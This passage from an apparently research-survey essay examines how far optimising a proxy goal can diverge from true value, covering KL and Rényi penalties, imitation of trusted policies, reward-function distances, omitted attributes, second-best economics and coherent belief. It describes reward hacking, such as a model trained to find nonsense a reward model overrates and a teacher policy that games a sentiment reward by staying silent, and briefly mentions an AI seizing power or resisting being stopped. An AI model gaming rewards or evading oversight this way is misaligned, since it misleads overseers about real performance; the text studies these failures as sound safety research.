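Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models to see which case applies in practice. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens and 16,000 sequences written by a language model. The scores looked approximately normal, and therefore light-tailed, except that one model's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. They also searched for sequences with unusually high scores. A policy that used the best sequence 1% of the time would gain less than 0.03 units of reward, even though it would be 13 nats from the original model.

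This is good evidence that heavy tails were not a problem for those models in ordinary use. It can't rule out rare sequences that the search missed among more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possibilities. Capping the reward would prevent unlimited gains, but it works badly when the real stakes are heavy-tailed. For example, a stock-trading program with capped rewards would be penalized no more for an enormous loss than for a large one.

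### Stricter limits than KL divergence

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, study limits between KL divergence and a ratio bound. The Rényi divergence of order α is

(1/(α − 1)) × ln( Σ N(x) (N(x)/T(x))^(α−1) )

As α approaches 1, this becomes KL divergence. As α grows, the largest ratios count for more, and in the limit only the very largest one counts. For the chemical plant, a limit of 1 nat has these effects:

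| Order of the divergence | Highest probability of the explosion |
|---|---|
| 1 (KL divergence) | 5.9% |
| 2 | 4 in 100,000 |
| 10 | 20 in a billion |
| Infinite (ratio bound) | 2.7 in a billion |

Zhang and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards, a fixed limit on a Rényi divergence of order above 1 limits how far the average reward can rise. In experiments, they made a reward model's scores heavy-tailed by raising them to the 6th, 8th or 10th power, and used a stronger reward model to judge the results. The stronger model's scores rose at first and then collapsed with a KL penalty, but generally rose and levelled off with Rényi penalties of order 2 to 10.

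In another experiment, they trained a language model to find token sequences that a reward model overrates, including nonsense. Scores from a second reward model, used as the judge, again fell with the KL penalty but not with Rényi penalties of order 2 and 4. Heavy tails can therefore appear when a program searches for errors, even if they don't appear in ordinary samples. These experiments probably overstate the advantage of Rényi penalties somewhat. A higher-order Rényi divergence is never smaller than KL divergence, so giving both the same weight makes the Rényi penalty stronger. The judge may also have errors of its own.

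In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) also recommend that the penalty compare the situations two policies reach rather than their actions, since small differences in action can lead to very different situations. They measure the difference with the chi-squared divergence, which is closely related to the Rényi divergence of order 2. This gives a guarantee about the true reward when the stated reward correlates with it in situations that the original policy reaches. With a correlation of 0.8 and a chi-squared divergence of 1, up to 0.6 standard deviations of any gain in the stated reward could be error, but a larger gain guarantees some improvement in the true reward. A follow-up paper, *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), explains that a weaker correlation requires the new policy to stay closer to the original.

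Laidlaw and colleagues tested this on traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose control and a language model. In all four, penalties on the situations reached led to higher true reward than penalties on actions.

### Imitations of a trusted policy

All these limits assume we can measure the distance to the trusted policy, but we usually have only an imitation of that policy. For instance, a language model trained on human writing imitates the people who wrote it.

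Training makes KL(trusted || imitation) small, whereas the limit on the new policy uses the opposite direction. Suppose careful operators never take a disastrous action, but the imitation takes it with probability 0.1%. KL(trusted || imitation) is only about 0.001 nats, so the imitation looks excellent. But a new policy within 1 nat of the imitation can take the action 22% of the time, and its KL divergence from the operators would then be infinite because they never take it.

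Cohen and colleagues argue that even an ideal imitation has this problem. They consider a learner that weighs every computer program that could have produced the human behaviour it has seen, favouring shorter ones. For any program that fits the data, another behaves identically until some event that has never happened before, and then does whatever gets the most reward. The event is not in the data, so the data contain no evidence against this second program.

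If the extra instructions take 20 bits, the learner must give the switch a probability of roughly one in a million. A new policy can wait for the event and make the switch, and its total divergence from the learner will be about 20 bits, or 14 nats, however long it continues afterwards. More training data barely helps, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring. Nobody can build this ideal learner, but the argument suggests that better prediction alone will not solve the problem.

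Cohen and colleagues looked for a similar effect in a real language model, Mixtral. They trained a program to play a teacher, rewarding it for positive feelings in a student's replies and limiting its total KL divergence from Mixtral to 10 or 20 nats per conversation. The program learned to say nothing for much of the conversation. The student then often said nothing either, which counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. Another language model rated the original Mixtral's teaching as better in 85% of comparisons with the 10-nat program and 89% with the 20-nat one.

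In these 256-token conversations, a limit of 10 nats averages about 0.04 nats per token. This average makes the limit look stricter than it is, because most of the divergence came from the switch to silence, and staying silent afterwards added little. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to consider the total divergence over a conversation. For the chemical plant, a total of 10 nats allows an explosion about half the time, and 21 nats allows one every time.

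They propose replacing the ordinary imitation with a pessimistic one, which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the trusted policy gives it. If three plausible models give a disastrous action probabilities of 0, 0.1% and 0.2%, the pessimistic imitation gives it 0. If the resulting probabilities add up to less than 1, the remainder is the probability that the agent asks a person for help.

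If the trusted policy is among the plausible models, the pessimistic imitation never gives an action more probability than the trusted policy does. Every ratio N(x)/T(x) is then at most the same ratio measured against the imitation, so a bound on the ratio or KL divergence from the imitation also holds for the trusted policy. Nobody yet knows how to compute a good pessimistic imitation for a large model. An agent that used one would also need people to answer its questions, though Cohen and colleagues cite a proof that the probability of asking for help falls towards zero over time.

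## Close goals under strong optimisation

Keeping a new policy close to a trusted one limits what it can achieve as well as the damage it can do. If we could instead give an agent nearly the right goal, we might be able to let it optimise freely. How much worse the result would be, judged by the right goal, depends on how we measure the distance between the two goals.

### Small errors everywhere

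Let f(x) be the true value of an outcome x, and g(x) the value that the agent's goal assigns to it. Suppose that f and g never differ by more than ε. Let x* be the best outcome by f, and x̂ the best by g, which the agent picks. Then

f(x̂) ≥ g(x̂) − ε ≥ g(x*) − ε ≥ f(x*) − 2ε

The middle step holds because no outcome has a higher g than x̂, and the other two use the limit on the difference. The agent therefore loses at most 2ε, however hard it searches. This is a proportional bound with L = 2, where distance is the largest difference between the goals and harm is regret, the value lost by following the wrong goal. The loss can reach 2ε. If f rates two outcomes at 0.60 and 0.50 and g rates both at 0.55, then ε is 0.05, and an agent that picks the second outcome loses 0.10.

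When an agent collects rewards over time, errors in its goal add up. Suppose each step's reward is between 0 and 1, a reward one step later counts for 99% as much, and the agent's goal is wrong by at most 0.001 per step. The total reward under the agent's goal then differs from the true total by at most 0.1, so the agent loses at most 0.2 out of a possible 100.

The same reasoning gives a more precise bound:

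loss ≤ [f(x*) − g(x*)] + [g(x̂) − f(x̂)]

The first bracket is the amount by which g underrates the best outcome, and the second is the amount by which it overrates the chosen one. *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (2020) proves a related bound and explains why the two errors have such different effects. A goal can underrate nearly every good outcome without doing harm, as long as it rates one of them about right, but overrating a single bad outcome can make the agent choose it.

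To use the 2ε bound, we need to know the largest error over all outcomes. Tests on random outcomes estimate only the average error or the share of outcomes with errors.

### One overrated outcome

Suppose there are a million outcomes with values between 0 and 1, and g gives the correct value for all of them except the worst, which it scores above all the others. Its average error is about one in a million. An agent that draws 100 outcomes at random, with replacement, and takes the one g scores highest has a 0.01% chance of choosing the worst. The chance rises to 63% with a million draws and 99.995% with 10 million, although g is equally accurate in all three cases.

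Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, study this problem in general. They define an optimiser as a rule that takes a goal g, a starting distribution over states of the world and a number k, the optimising power, and returns a new distribution. It has to meet three conditions:

- When k is zero, the distribution does not change.
- The average of g never falls as k rises.
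- As k grows without limit, the average of g approaches its highest possible value, and nearly all the probability moves to states where g is close to that value.

One example is the Boltzmann optimiser, which multiplies the probability of each state x by e^(k·g(x)) and then rescales the results to add up to 1.

A goal g is catastrophic for f if every optimiser, from every starting distribution, drives the average of f to its lowest possible value as k grows. It is η-catastrophic if the average of f always ends up at or below η. Both definitions exclude goals that meet the condition under most optimisers but not all.

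Cross and colleagues give the example of an agent that controls two switches at a railway junction as two trains approach:

| Result | Value to people | Value to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

If all four results start equally likely, a Boltzmann optimiser with the agent's goal raises the probability of a crash from 25% to 31% at k = 1, 70% at k = 10 and 99.3% at k = 50. An optimiser with people's values as its goal would lower that probability to about 0.01% at k = 10.

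They then ask which goals could pass a test that allows at most a share β of states to have the wrong value. If people do not value all states equally and no state has the perfect value of 1, a catastrophic goal can pass whenever the test allows even one state to have the wrong value. The proof raises the value of the worst state in f to 1. For a junction with 20 switches, a test could therefore exclude every catastrophic goal only by requiring the correct value for all 1,048,576 settings.

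Perfect states increase the number of errors a goal needs to be catastrophic. If f takes at least three different values and m states are perfect, a catastrophic goal must be wrong about at least m + 1 states. If 100,000 of a million states are perfect, that is just over 10% of all states. But a goal with one error can still be dangerous. If it rates the worst state at 1, that state ties with the 100,000 perfect ones. A Boltzmann optimiser that starts from equal probabilities would reach the worst state only once in 100,001 times, but another optimiser could reach it every time. The tie also depends on the assumption that no goal can assign a value above 1.

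Cross and colleagues prove that in a continuous world, no test of this kind can rule out every catastrophic goal. In their setting, each state is a point in an n-dimensional cube, and goals are continuous functions that take every value from 0 to 1. A goal passes if it differs from f by more than α on less than a share β of random samples. However small α and β are, they can construct a catastrophic goal that passes. They trim the highest and lowest values of f by less than α, then add a thin spike that rises to 1 at the worst state and another that falls to 0 at a different state, which restores the full range of values. The goal passes because the spikes can be thin enough to cover less than a share β of the samples, yet the worst state is now the only one with a value of 1.

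In high dimensions, random tests can miss a spike even if it is not thin. In 20 dimensions, a spike whose radius is a tenth of the cube's width fills less than one part in 10²¹ of the cube. Requiring goals to change gradually would therefore help random tests find spikes in one or two dimensions, but hardly at all in 20.

These theorems show that catastrophic goals can pass a test, not that training is likely to produce them. Cross and colleagues consider their spike construction unnatural, and they expect the most natural goals that pass a strict test to be well aligned. To estimate the risk, we would need to know how likely training is to produce each goal. We could assume that simpler goals are more likely, but simplicity depends on the language used to measure it, and we could make any given goal as likely or unlikely as we want by choosing the right language. The theorems also concern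 unlimited optimising power, which no real agent has.

### The right things in the wrong proportions

A goal can include everything people care about and still weigh those things differently than people do. Cross and colleagues imagine an agent that runs a restaurant and cares about the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. Suppose that meals m and satisfaction s are limited by m² + s² ≤ 100, and that people value m + s. The best result is 7.07 of each, for a total value of 14.1. An agent that values m + 0.9s instead chooses m = 7.43 and s = 6.69, which is about 0.1% less valuable to people. An agent that gives satisfaction almost no weight chooses m near 10 and s near 0, for a total value of about 10.

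Small errors in the weights matter more when the limit is a straight line. If the limit is m + s ≤ 10 and people value m + 1.05s, they want the restaurant to put everything into satisfaction, which gives them a value of 10.5. An agent that values m + 0.95s puts everything into meals, which gives them a value of 10. The agent's plan is the opposite of what people want, although they lose only about 5% of the value.

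An agent that values every attribute ends up on the frontier, whatever weights it gives them. The frontier is the set of states where raising one attribute means lowering another. Cross and colleagues prove that, if the attributes are bounded, an η-catastrophic goal of this kind exists if and only if some state on the frontier is worth η or less to people. In the example with the curved limit, the lowest value on the frontier is 10, so full optimisation cannot leave people with less than 10, although the worst possible state is worth 0. Such a goal can be completely catastrophic only if the set of possible states has a shape that Cross and colleagues call "not terribly natural".

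### Distances between reward functions

In reinforcement learning, the goal is a reward function, which assigns a number to each step an agent can take. Only its ranking of policies matters, so doubling every reward makes no difference. Ordinary straight-line (L2) distance does not reflect this. If a reward function R does not rate all policies equally, then 0.001R and −0.001R are very close in L2 distance but rank policies in opposite orders. The 2ε bound still holds for them, but the tiny loss it allows can be the whole difference in reward between the best and worst policies.

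Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, propose a family of distances that avoid this problem by standardising the reward functions:

1. Remove any part of the reward that cannot affect the ranking of policies. An example is potential shaping, which gives the agent a bonus for entering a state and takes it back when the agent leaves. Another is moving reward between the possible results of an action without changing the average.
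2. Divide what remains by its overall size.
3. Measure the distance between the two standardised functions.

If an agent repeatedly chooses between the same three actions in the same situation, one version of step 1 simply subtracts the average reward. The table uses this version, with the final distance halved so that it runs from 0 to 1:

| True rewards | Learned rewards | L2 distance | STARC distance | Share of possible reward lost |
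|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 100, 200, 300 | 370 | 0 | None |
| 1, 2, 3 | 1, 3, 2 | 1.4 | 0.5 | Half |
| 0.001, 0.002, 0.003 | 0.003, 0.002, 0.001 | 0.003 | 1 | All |

Skalse and colleagues call a distance d "sound" if there is a constant U such that, whenever an agent switches to a policy that the learned reward rates at least as highly,

loss in true reward ≤ U × (highest − lowest possible true reward) × d

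They call a distance "complete" if there is also a positive constant L such that some switch of this kind loses at least L times the same product. If a distance is both sound and complete, a small distance is necessary and sufficient for low regret. They prove that every STARC distance is sound and complete when there are finitely many states and actions, and that any other sound and complete distance agrees with STARC up to constant factors.

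The lower bound covers all switches between policies, not only switches to the best one. For example, three actions might have true rewards of 1, 2 and 3 but learned rewards of 2, 1 and 3. The distance is then 0.5, but an agent that optimises fully still picks the right action. The loss occurs only if a weaker agent switches from the second action to the first.

The constant U can also be too large to be useful. Suppose an agent has a million actions whose true rewards are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the learned reward is right except that it rates the worst action just above the best. The agent then picks the worst action and loses all the reward it could have had, but the STARC distance based on L2 is only about 0.0017, so U has to be at least 577. A STARC distance based on the largest difference would put the two reward functions far apart, but we would have to check every action to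 compute it.

Skalse and colleagues tested their STARC distances on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments. The correlation with regret was 0.86 for a standard STARC distance and 0.78 for each of two earlier measures. In a continuous task with a simulated robot arm, they had to estimate the distances from samples. The estimates put four alternative rewards in the correct order, but a reward equivalent to the true one got a distance of about 0.9 instead of 0, on a scale from 0 to 2. Such estimates are useful for comparing learned rewards, but not for proving that a learned reward is close to the true one.

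### Goals inferred from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning is used to infer people's goals from what they do. It requires assuming a behavioural model, a rule that connects goals to actions. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) use STARC distance to study what happens when this model is slightly wrong.

Even a small error in the observed behaviour can be serious. One common model assumes that people are more likely to choose better actions but sometimes choose worse ones. In its standard form, a person who gets a reward of 0.001 from one action and 0 from another picks the first 50.025% of the time. If we swap the rewards, the figure is 49.975%. The two goals are opposites, but we would need about 16 million choices to distinguish them reliably. Skalse and Abate prove that in every model where behaviour varies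 continuously with reward, two goals can be almost as far apart as possible and still lead to behaviour that is as similar as one likes. Fixing the overall size of the rewards does not help, because almost all of a reward function can consist of parts that do not affect behaviour.

Small errors about how much people discount the future can be just as damaging. Suppose a person values a reward one step later at 99.01% of an immediate one, and the algorithm assumes 99%. A reward function can include a bonus of a million for entering a certain state and a penalty for leaving it that exactly cancels the bonus at one of these discount rates. At the other rate, about 100 units are left over each time the person enters the state, which may be more than all the other rewards. Skalse and Abate prove that any error in the discount rate, however small, makes it impossible to guarantee a STARC distance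 below 0.5 between the inferred and true rewards. The same is true of small errors about how actions affect the world. Misjudging how randomly people choose does no harm in the standard models, because it only changes the scale of the inferred rewards.

These are worst cases over all possible reward functions. An algorithm that favours small or simple rewards would probably not infer a bonus of a million. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the set of rewards might avoid the problem, but the set still has to contain the true reward.

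### Goals that leave something out

A goal can also be wrong because it omits something people value. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes a system that recommends online content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The true value is the sum of these four attributes, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement and diversity are harder, and well-being is extremely difficult. The designers include only revenue and engagement in the system's goal.

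Suppose that no attribute can go below zero, and that revenue and engagement start at 3 while diversity and well-being start at 6.4, for a total of 18.8. As the system shifts resources towards revenue and engagement, the two attributes in its goal, the total can rise to 20, when all four attributes are at 5. It then falls to 14.1, when revenue and engagement are at 7.07 and diversity and well-being are at zero. Someone who watched only the first half of this process would think the goal was a good one.

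Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible level there. Otherwise, the agent could lower that attribute further and use the freed resources to raise an included one. They also prove that the true value can fall below any level if two conditions hold. The first is that, for every level of value, the feasible states that are at least that good form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, pushing any attribute far enough becomes impossible or undesirable. The second is that the lowest possible level of some omitted attribute is low enough.

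Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* objects that the theorem does not show that optimisation makes things worse in any actual case, because the omitted attributes may have a safe minimum. Suppose the true value is x + y, neither attribute can go below zero, and 2ˣ + 2ʸ can be at most 20. An agent that cares only about x ends up with x at about 4.25 and y at 0. The true value falls if both attributes started at 3, but rises if both started at 2. The paper also points out that the theorem excludes every value function with a lowest possible value, including any on a scale from 0 to 1, although omissions can clearly do harm in those cases too.

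Neth suggests a different condition, which is that some omitted attribute is above its minimum today and every feasible state in which it is at its minimum is worse than today's. If this condition holds, full optimisation leaves people worse off than doing nothing. Accepting the condition means assuming most of the conclusion, but we can check whether it holds for particular attributes. It holds for breathable air but probably not for the variety of wallpaper.

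Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose that the agent keep attributes omitted from its goal at their current levels, or that people update the goal regularly. Neth replies that people would have to measure the attributes they left out because they were hard to measure. Stopping the agent when things start to get worse requires much less knowledge, but it works only if people notice in time and the agent lets them stop it.

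### How much people would have to specify

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, a goal must contain at least D/p bits of information about people's values before an agent can safely optimise it without limit. p measures how reliably a fully informed agent could bring about any one particular outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. D is the KL divergence between two weighted coin flips, one with a probability of heads equal to the lowest acceptable value, and the other with a probability slightly above the value of optimising an arbitrary goal.

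If those probabilities are 0.5 and 0.001, D is about 4 bits. If p is one in a million, the minimum is then 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, about as much as the text of a novel. If p is one in 10¹⁵, the minimum is 500 terabytes. Marklund and colleagues think the requirement is prohibitive in the real world, because describing a single outcome might take terabytes and a safe goal might need to cover millions or billions of outcomes. But the requirement depends almost entirely on p, and nobody knows p for the real world.

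The theorem also assumes that knowing the value of one outcome doesn't help predict the value of any other. A more general version allows groups of outcomes with the same value but still treats the groups as unrelated. Human values have far more structure than this. For example, someone who learns that people dislike train crashes can guess that they dislike plane crashes too. The true requirement could therefore be much lower than the theorem suggests.

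Marklund and colleagues also prove that a goal containing very little information can still be useful if the agent optimises weakly enough, for instance under a KL penalty. They define a safe starting point as an agent that knows nothing about the world and so can't do much in it.

### The dispute over fragile values

Much of this work develops an idea from Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2009 essay "Value is Fragile". He argued that a future not shaped by reliably inherited human values would contain almost nothing worthwhile. In one of his examples, an AI that has all our values except our dislike of boredom might fill the future with endless repetitions of a single, highly optimised experience.

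Katja Grace, who researches the future of AI, has replied that a learning system's errors may not be like leaving out a whole component. A program that learns to draw faces, for example, may get the ears slightly wrong but is unlikely to leave out noses. If goals learned from large amounts of human data have errors like these, the theorems about omitted attributes may not apply to them.

This seems a good reply to Yudkowsky's examples, but it doesn't deal with the overrated outcome. An agent that searches hard ends up with the outcome that scores highest on its goal, where the error may be the largest rather than a typical one. The overrated nonsense in Zhang and colleagues' experiment is an example.

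A system that learns values only approximately could reduce this danger by being pessimistic and giving a low rating to any outcome very different from those in its training data. By the more precise bound at the start of this section, this loses little value as long as at least one very good outcome keeps roughly the right rating. However, the system would miss any unfamiliar outcomes that were much better.

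A fragile goal, one whose maximum is terrible, can still do little harm in an AI that never pushes the world near that maximum. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith criticises a central argument of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He argues that an AI with quite alien motivations could still be safe if it followed instructions on the inputs it actually received. On this view, designers need good behaviour in the situations that matter, which is much easier to achieve than a goal that is safe to maximise without limit. But those situations may include some in which the AI could seize power, and designers can hardly test those realistically.

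Researchers could settle part of this dispute by training goals on human judgements, optimising them with increasing strength, and having people rate the outcomes. If Yudkowsky is right, the ratings should eventually collapse, and better training data should only delay this. If Grace is right, the ratings should level off near their peak, and the worst overrated outcome that a search can find should become less serious as the data improve. Neth cites a 2023 study by Gao and colleagues in which true value rose and then fell as a program optimised a simplified reward model. This supports Yudkowsky for reward models of that kind, but it doesn't show whether better ones would fail the same way.

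To test Carlsmith's view, researchers would need to find out how hard capable AI systems pursue their goals, and whether they choose extreme plans when ordinary ones would do. Researchers can only run these experiments on existing systems, so they would have to extrapolate to stronger optimisers. The experiments would not reveal a thin spike until the search was strong enough to find it.

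## Meeting most requirements but not all

Many safety specifications are lists of requirements, and the simplest measure of a system's distance from such a specification is the number of requirements it doesn't meet. Inspectors use this measure in checklists, and companies use it in compliance scores. A plant that meets 19 of 20 requirements scores 95%. The score is a good guide to safety only if meeting one more requirement never makes a system more dangerous. That is often true, but economists showed in the 1950s that it can be false even in simple cases.

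### The theory of the second best

Suppose a factory is the only producer of a chemical. It can sell Q tonnes a day at 100 − Q dollars a tonne. Each tonne costs $20 to make and does $30 of pollution damage to the neighbours. An ideal market would meet two conditions: the price would equal the producer's cost, and the producer would pay for its pollution. Competition would achieve the first, and a tax of $30 a tonne would achieve the second. In the table, welfare is the most that buyers would pay for the chemical, minus the cost of making it and the damage from pollution.

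| Reform | Conditions unmet | Price | Tonnes a day | Welfare a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | $60 | 40 | $1,200 |
| Competition only | 1 | $20 | 80 | $800 |
| Tax only | 1 | $75 | 25 | $938 |
| Both | 0 | $50 | 50 | $1,250 |

Making both reforms gains $50 a day, but competition alone loses $400 and the tax alone loses $262. The monopolist's high price was limiting the pollution, so competition alone leads to far too much output. The tax alone raises a price that was already too high.

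If a tax is impossible, the best price is $50, well above the $20 it costs to make a tonne. The government could cap the monopolist's price at that level. Neither condition would then hold, but output and welfare would be the same as with both reforms.

Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster proved a general version of this result in 1956, and Wiens (2019) reconstructs their proof in *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think*. Lipsey and Lancaster look for the quantities of n goods that maximise welfare, given limits on what the economy can produce. At the best combination, for every pair of goods, the rate at which people would willingly swap one for the other equals the rate at which producers can turn one into the other. They then add a constraint that keeps these two rates unequal for one pair. This generally adds a term to the equation each good must satisfy at the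 optimum, so the best remaining combination usually has unequal rates for the other pairs too, even though nothing prevents them from being equal.

The main exception is when the functions are separable, which roughly means that the effect of changing one quantity doesn't depend on the others. Wiens reports that economists consider this unlikely in an economy with thousands of products. The theorem proves only that we can't assume meeting the remaining conditions is best, not that it is always a mistake. Breaking another condition can even help, as *Welfare Economics and Second-Best Theory* points out. For example, turning a competitive, untaxed chemical industry into a monopoly would raise welfare by $400 a day.

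Economists disagree about what to do when nobody knows enough to calculate the second-best policy. Yew-Kwang Ng argued that, under quite general assumptions, the best policy is then to meet the ideal conditions one at a time. Lipsey, who has long held that the effect of any single change depends on its context, disputes this in *A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory* (2012).

Wiens thinks that political philosophers apply the theorem too freely. In his example, freedom, equality and security each range from 0 to 1, and a society's value is their product. The three compete, so freedom plus equality² × security² must equal 1. The best society has 0.67 for freedom and 0.76 for each of the others. If equality cannot exceed 0.6, the best response is to keep freedom at 0.67 and raise security to 0.96, which restores all the lost value. Wiens considers this the adjustment anyone would expect. He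 argues that surprises arise only when something upsets the ideal balance between two values. His example doesn't demonstrate this well, because its two rules about balance are the same equation, so no society could keep one and break the other. But it does show a problem with checklists, because an inspector who required the ideal level of each value would count the extra security as a second failure.

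### The fallacy of approximation

The philosopher David Estlund calls the corresponding error about ideals the "fallacy of approximation". Hammerton and Patra, in *What is the Fallacy of Approximation?*, reconstruct the reasoning he criticises, which in slightly stricter form is:

1. Situation A falls short of the ideal, but it meets every condition that situation B meets and at least one more.
2. Meeting more of the ideal's conditions, without giving up any, is always better.
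3. Therefore, A is better than B.

The argument is valid, but premise 2 is false in general. Suppose a doctor prescribes one pill for a dangerous heart condition and another for the first pill's severe side effects. If the second pill is out of stock, taking the first alone may be worse than taking neither. Estlund (2020), in *Precis of Utopophobia*, gives the example of a patient who will live if one doctor operates and another stitches the wound. If nobody is going to stitch the wound, the surgeon should not operate, because the patient would die in agony instead of painlessly.

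Using a compliance score requires assuming even more than premise 2, because the score also compares systems that fail different requirements and weights each requirement equally. The political theorist Robert Goodin imagines a buyer whose ideal car is a new silver Rolls-Royce. A new silver Ford has two of these three features and a year-old black Mercedes has none, but a buyer who mainly wants luxury may prefer the Mercedes.

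Partly meeting a single requirement can also be worthless. In one of Hammerton and Patra's examples, the government adds $1,000 to a pension if the saver contributes at least $1,000. Someone who contributes $900, or 90% of the minimum, gets nothing from the government.

Defenders of approximation can reply that many requirements do not interact. If the prescription is a rub for a sprained ankle and drops for dry eyes, either one helps without the other. When each unmet requirement does its own separate harm, the total harm is the sum of those harms, so

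harm ≤ (largest single harm) × (number of requirements unmet)

This is a proportional bound. If no single failure costs more than $5,000, three failures cost at most $15,000, and engineers can fix them in any order, since each fix brings a gain. The factory's losses also satisfy a bound of this form, with L = $450 per unmet condition. But that bound doesn't help in choosing reforms, because the largest loss occurs when only one condition is unmet.

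When only a few requirements interact, we can combine them into one, such as "take both pills or neither". But the interactions can be hard to find, because a list of 20 requirements has 190 pairs to check, and some interactions may involve three or more requirements.

Hammerton and Patra add that closeness to an ideal can be good evidence without being proof. Weight ranks plain gold coins perfectly by market value. It ranks gold jewellery only fairly well, because craftsmanship also matters, and it would be nearly useless for valuing a bangle that Princess Diana wore. They also note that someone who knew enough to be certain of premise 2 would usually already know the value of each option and not need to approximate it. A compliance score is therefore most useful to people who know which requirements matter but not exactly how much, and who have some reason to think that the requirements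 work separately.

### Duties that arise from a breach

Some requirements apply only after someone has broken another one. A borrower who returns a library book late, for example, has to pay a fine. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* calls these contrary-to-duty obligations. The best-known example is Roderick Chisholm's from 1963, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Bit More on Chisholm's Paradox* presents as four sentences:

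- Jones ought to go to help his neighbours.
- If he goes, he ought to tell them he is coming.
- If he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
- He doesn't go.

In the ideal case, Jones goes to his neighbours and tells them he is coming. If he stays at home but says he is coming, he matches the ideal in one respect out of two. If he stays at home and says nothing, he matches it in neither, but the neighbours will not wait for him. A checklist based only on the ideal case therefore wrongly ranks the false promise above silence. Including the third sentence as a requirement corrects this, because silence then breaks one rule and the false promise breaks two.

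Such rules are hard to express in logic. Jones ought to go, and ought to tell if he goes, so it seems that he ought to tell. But he isn't going, and ought not to tell if he isn't going, so it also seems that he ought not to tell. Some philosophers reject the first inference because they think it describes only what Jones should do in ideal circumstances. Their view has the awkward consequence that if a man is going to kill his mother, and ought to do it gently if he does it at all, he acquires a duty to kill her gently. Others accept the second inference only when it is already settled that Jones will not go.

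One early solution ranks all possible situations from best to worst. "If Jones doesn't go, he ought not to tell" is then true because he doesn't tell in the best situations where he doesn't go. A specification that is only a set of acceptable behaviours doesn't rank the failures, so any ranking of them has to come from the distance measure or from extra rules. Engineers therefore need to specify what a system should do after it has broken a rule.

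Rules of this kind don't excuse the original failure. Estlund (2017), in *Prime Justice*, discusses a professor who ought to accept a book review and write it, but who will not write it even if he accepts. Perhaps he should decline, but only because he won't write the review. He still ought to accept and write it, whatever he does.

### Approaching coherent beliefs

In the theory of rational belief, moving closer to the ideal brings guaranteed benefits, provided the move is in the right direction. The ideal is coherence, which means that a person's degrees of confidence obey the laws of probability. Someone who is 60% confident that it will rain and 60% confident that it won't is incoherent, because the two figures should add up to 100%.

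This person would pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, and 60 cents for one that pays $1 if it doesn't. A bookmaker can sell them both tickets for $1.20 and pay back only $1, whatever the weather. Philosophers call a set of bets with a guaranteed loss a Dutch book. The table also shows the error of each pair of beliefs, found by squaring the gap between each degree of confidence and the truth (1 or 0) and adding the squares.

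| Confidence in rain and in no rain | Sure loss | Error if it rains | Error if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 60% | 20 cents | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 55% and 55% | 10 cents | 0.505 | 0.505 |
| 50% and 50% | None | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 90% and 10% | None | 0.02 | 1.62 |

Moving from 60% and 60% towards 50% and 50% reduces both the sure loss and the error, whether or not it rains. The beliefs in the last row are fully coherent too, but if it doesn't rain, they are much less accurate than the incoherent beliefs in the first row.

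Plotting each pair of beliefs as a point on a graph shows why the direction matters. The coherent pairs form a straight line between (1, 0), which is the truth if it rains, and (0, 1), which is the truth if it doesn't. Moving from (0.6, 0.6) straight towards the nearest point on this line brings us closer to both ends. The same argument works for larger sets of beliefs, because the coherent ones form a convex set (one that contains the straight line between any two of its points) and every possible truth belongs to it.

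Julia Staffel, partly with Glauber De Bona, has developed a general theory of such improvements. In her book *Unsettled Thoughts*, she argues that less irrational beliefs are generally more accurate and better at guiding action. According to Konek's summary of her result in *Degrees of incoherence, Dutch bookability & guidance value*, there is always some way to nudge incoherent beliefs towards coherence that is guaranteed to improve accuracy and reduce exposure to Dutch books. Konek thinks Staffel's argument needs a small tweak.

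The result depends on a suitable measure of incoherence. *Measuring the overall incoherence of credence functions* (Staffel, 2015) compares several. One considers only which groups of beliefs are coherent. It cannot distinguish 60% and 60% from 51% and 51%, since in both cases each belief is coherent alone but the two together are not. Other measures use the sure loss, adjusted for the size of the bets, because the same beliefs lose ten times as much on bets ten times as large. A third kind uses the distance to the nearest coherent beliefs. Staffel favours one sure-loss measure and a distance measure that corresponds to it.

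If the prize on each ticket is at most $1, the largest sure loss in dollars equals the smallest total change in confidence that would make the beliefs coherent. For confidences of 60% and 60%, both are 0.2. This is a proportional bound with L = 1. If the harm is squared error instead, straight-line distance is the suitable measure of incoherence. A measure is suitable if moving directly towards the coherent beliefs that are nearest by that measure is guaranteed to reduce the harm in question.

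The factory can also reach its ideal through steps that each raise welfare. The government could lower a price cap from $60 to $50 while raising the pollution tax from zero to $30. Halfway there, with a cap of $55 and a tax of $15, welfare would be about $1,238 a day. Both conditions would remain unmet until the end, so a checklist would show no progress before then.

### Goals with one element reversed

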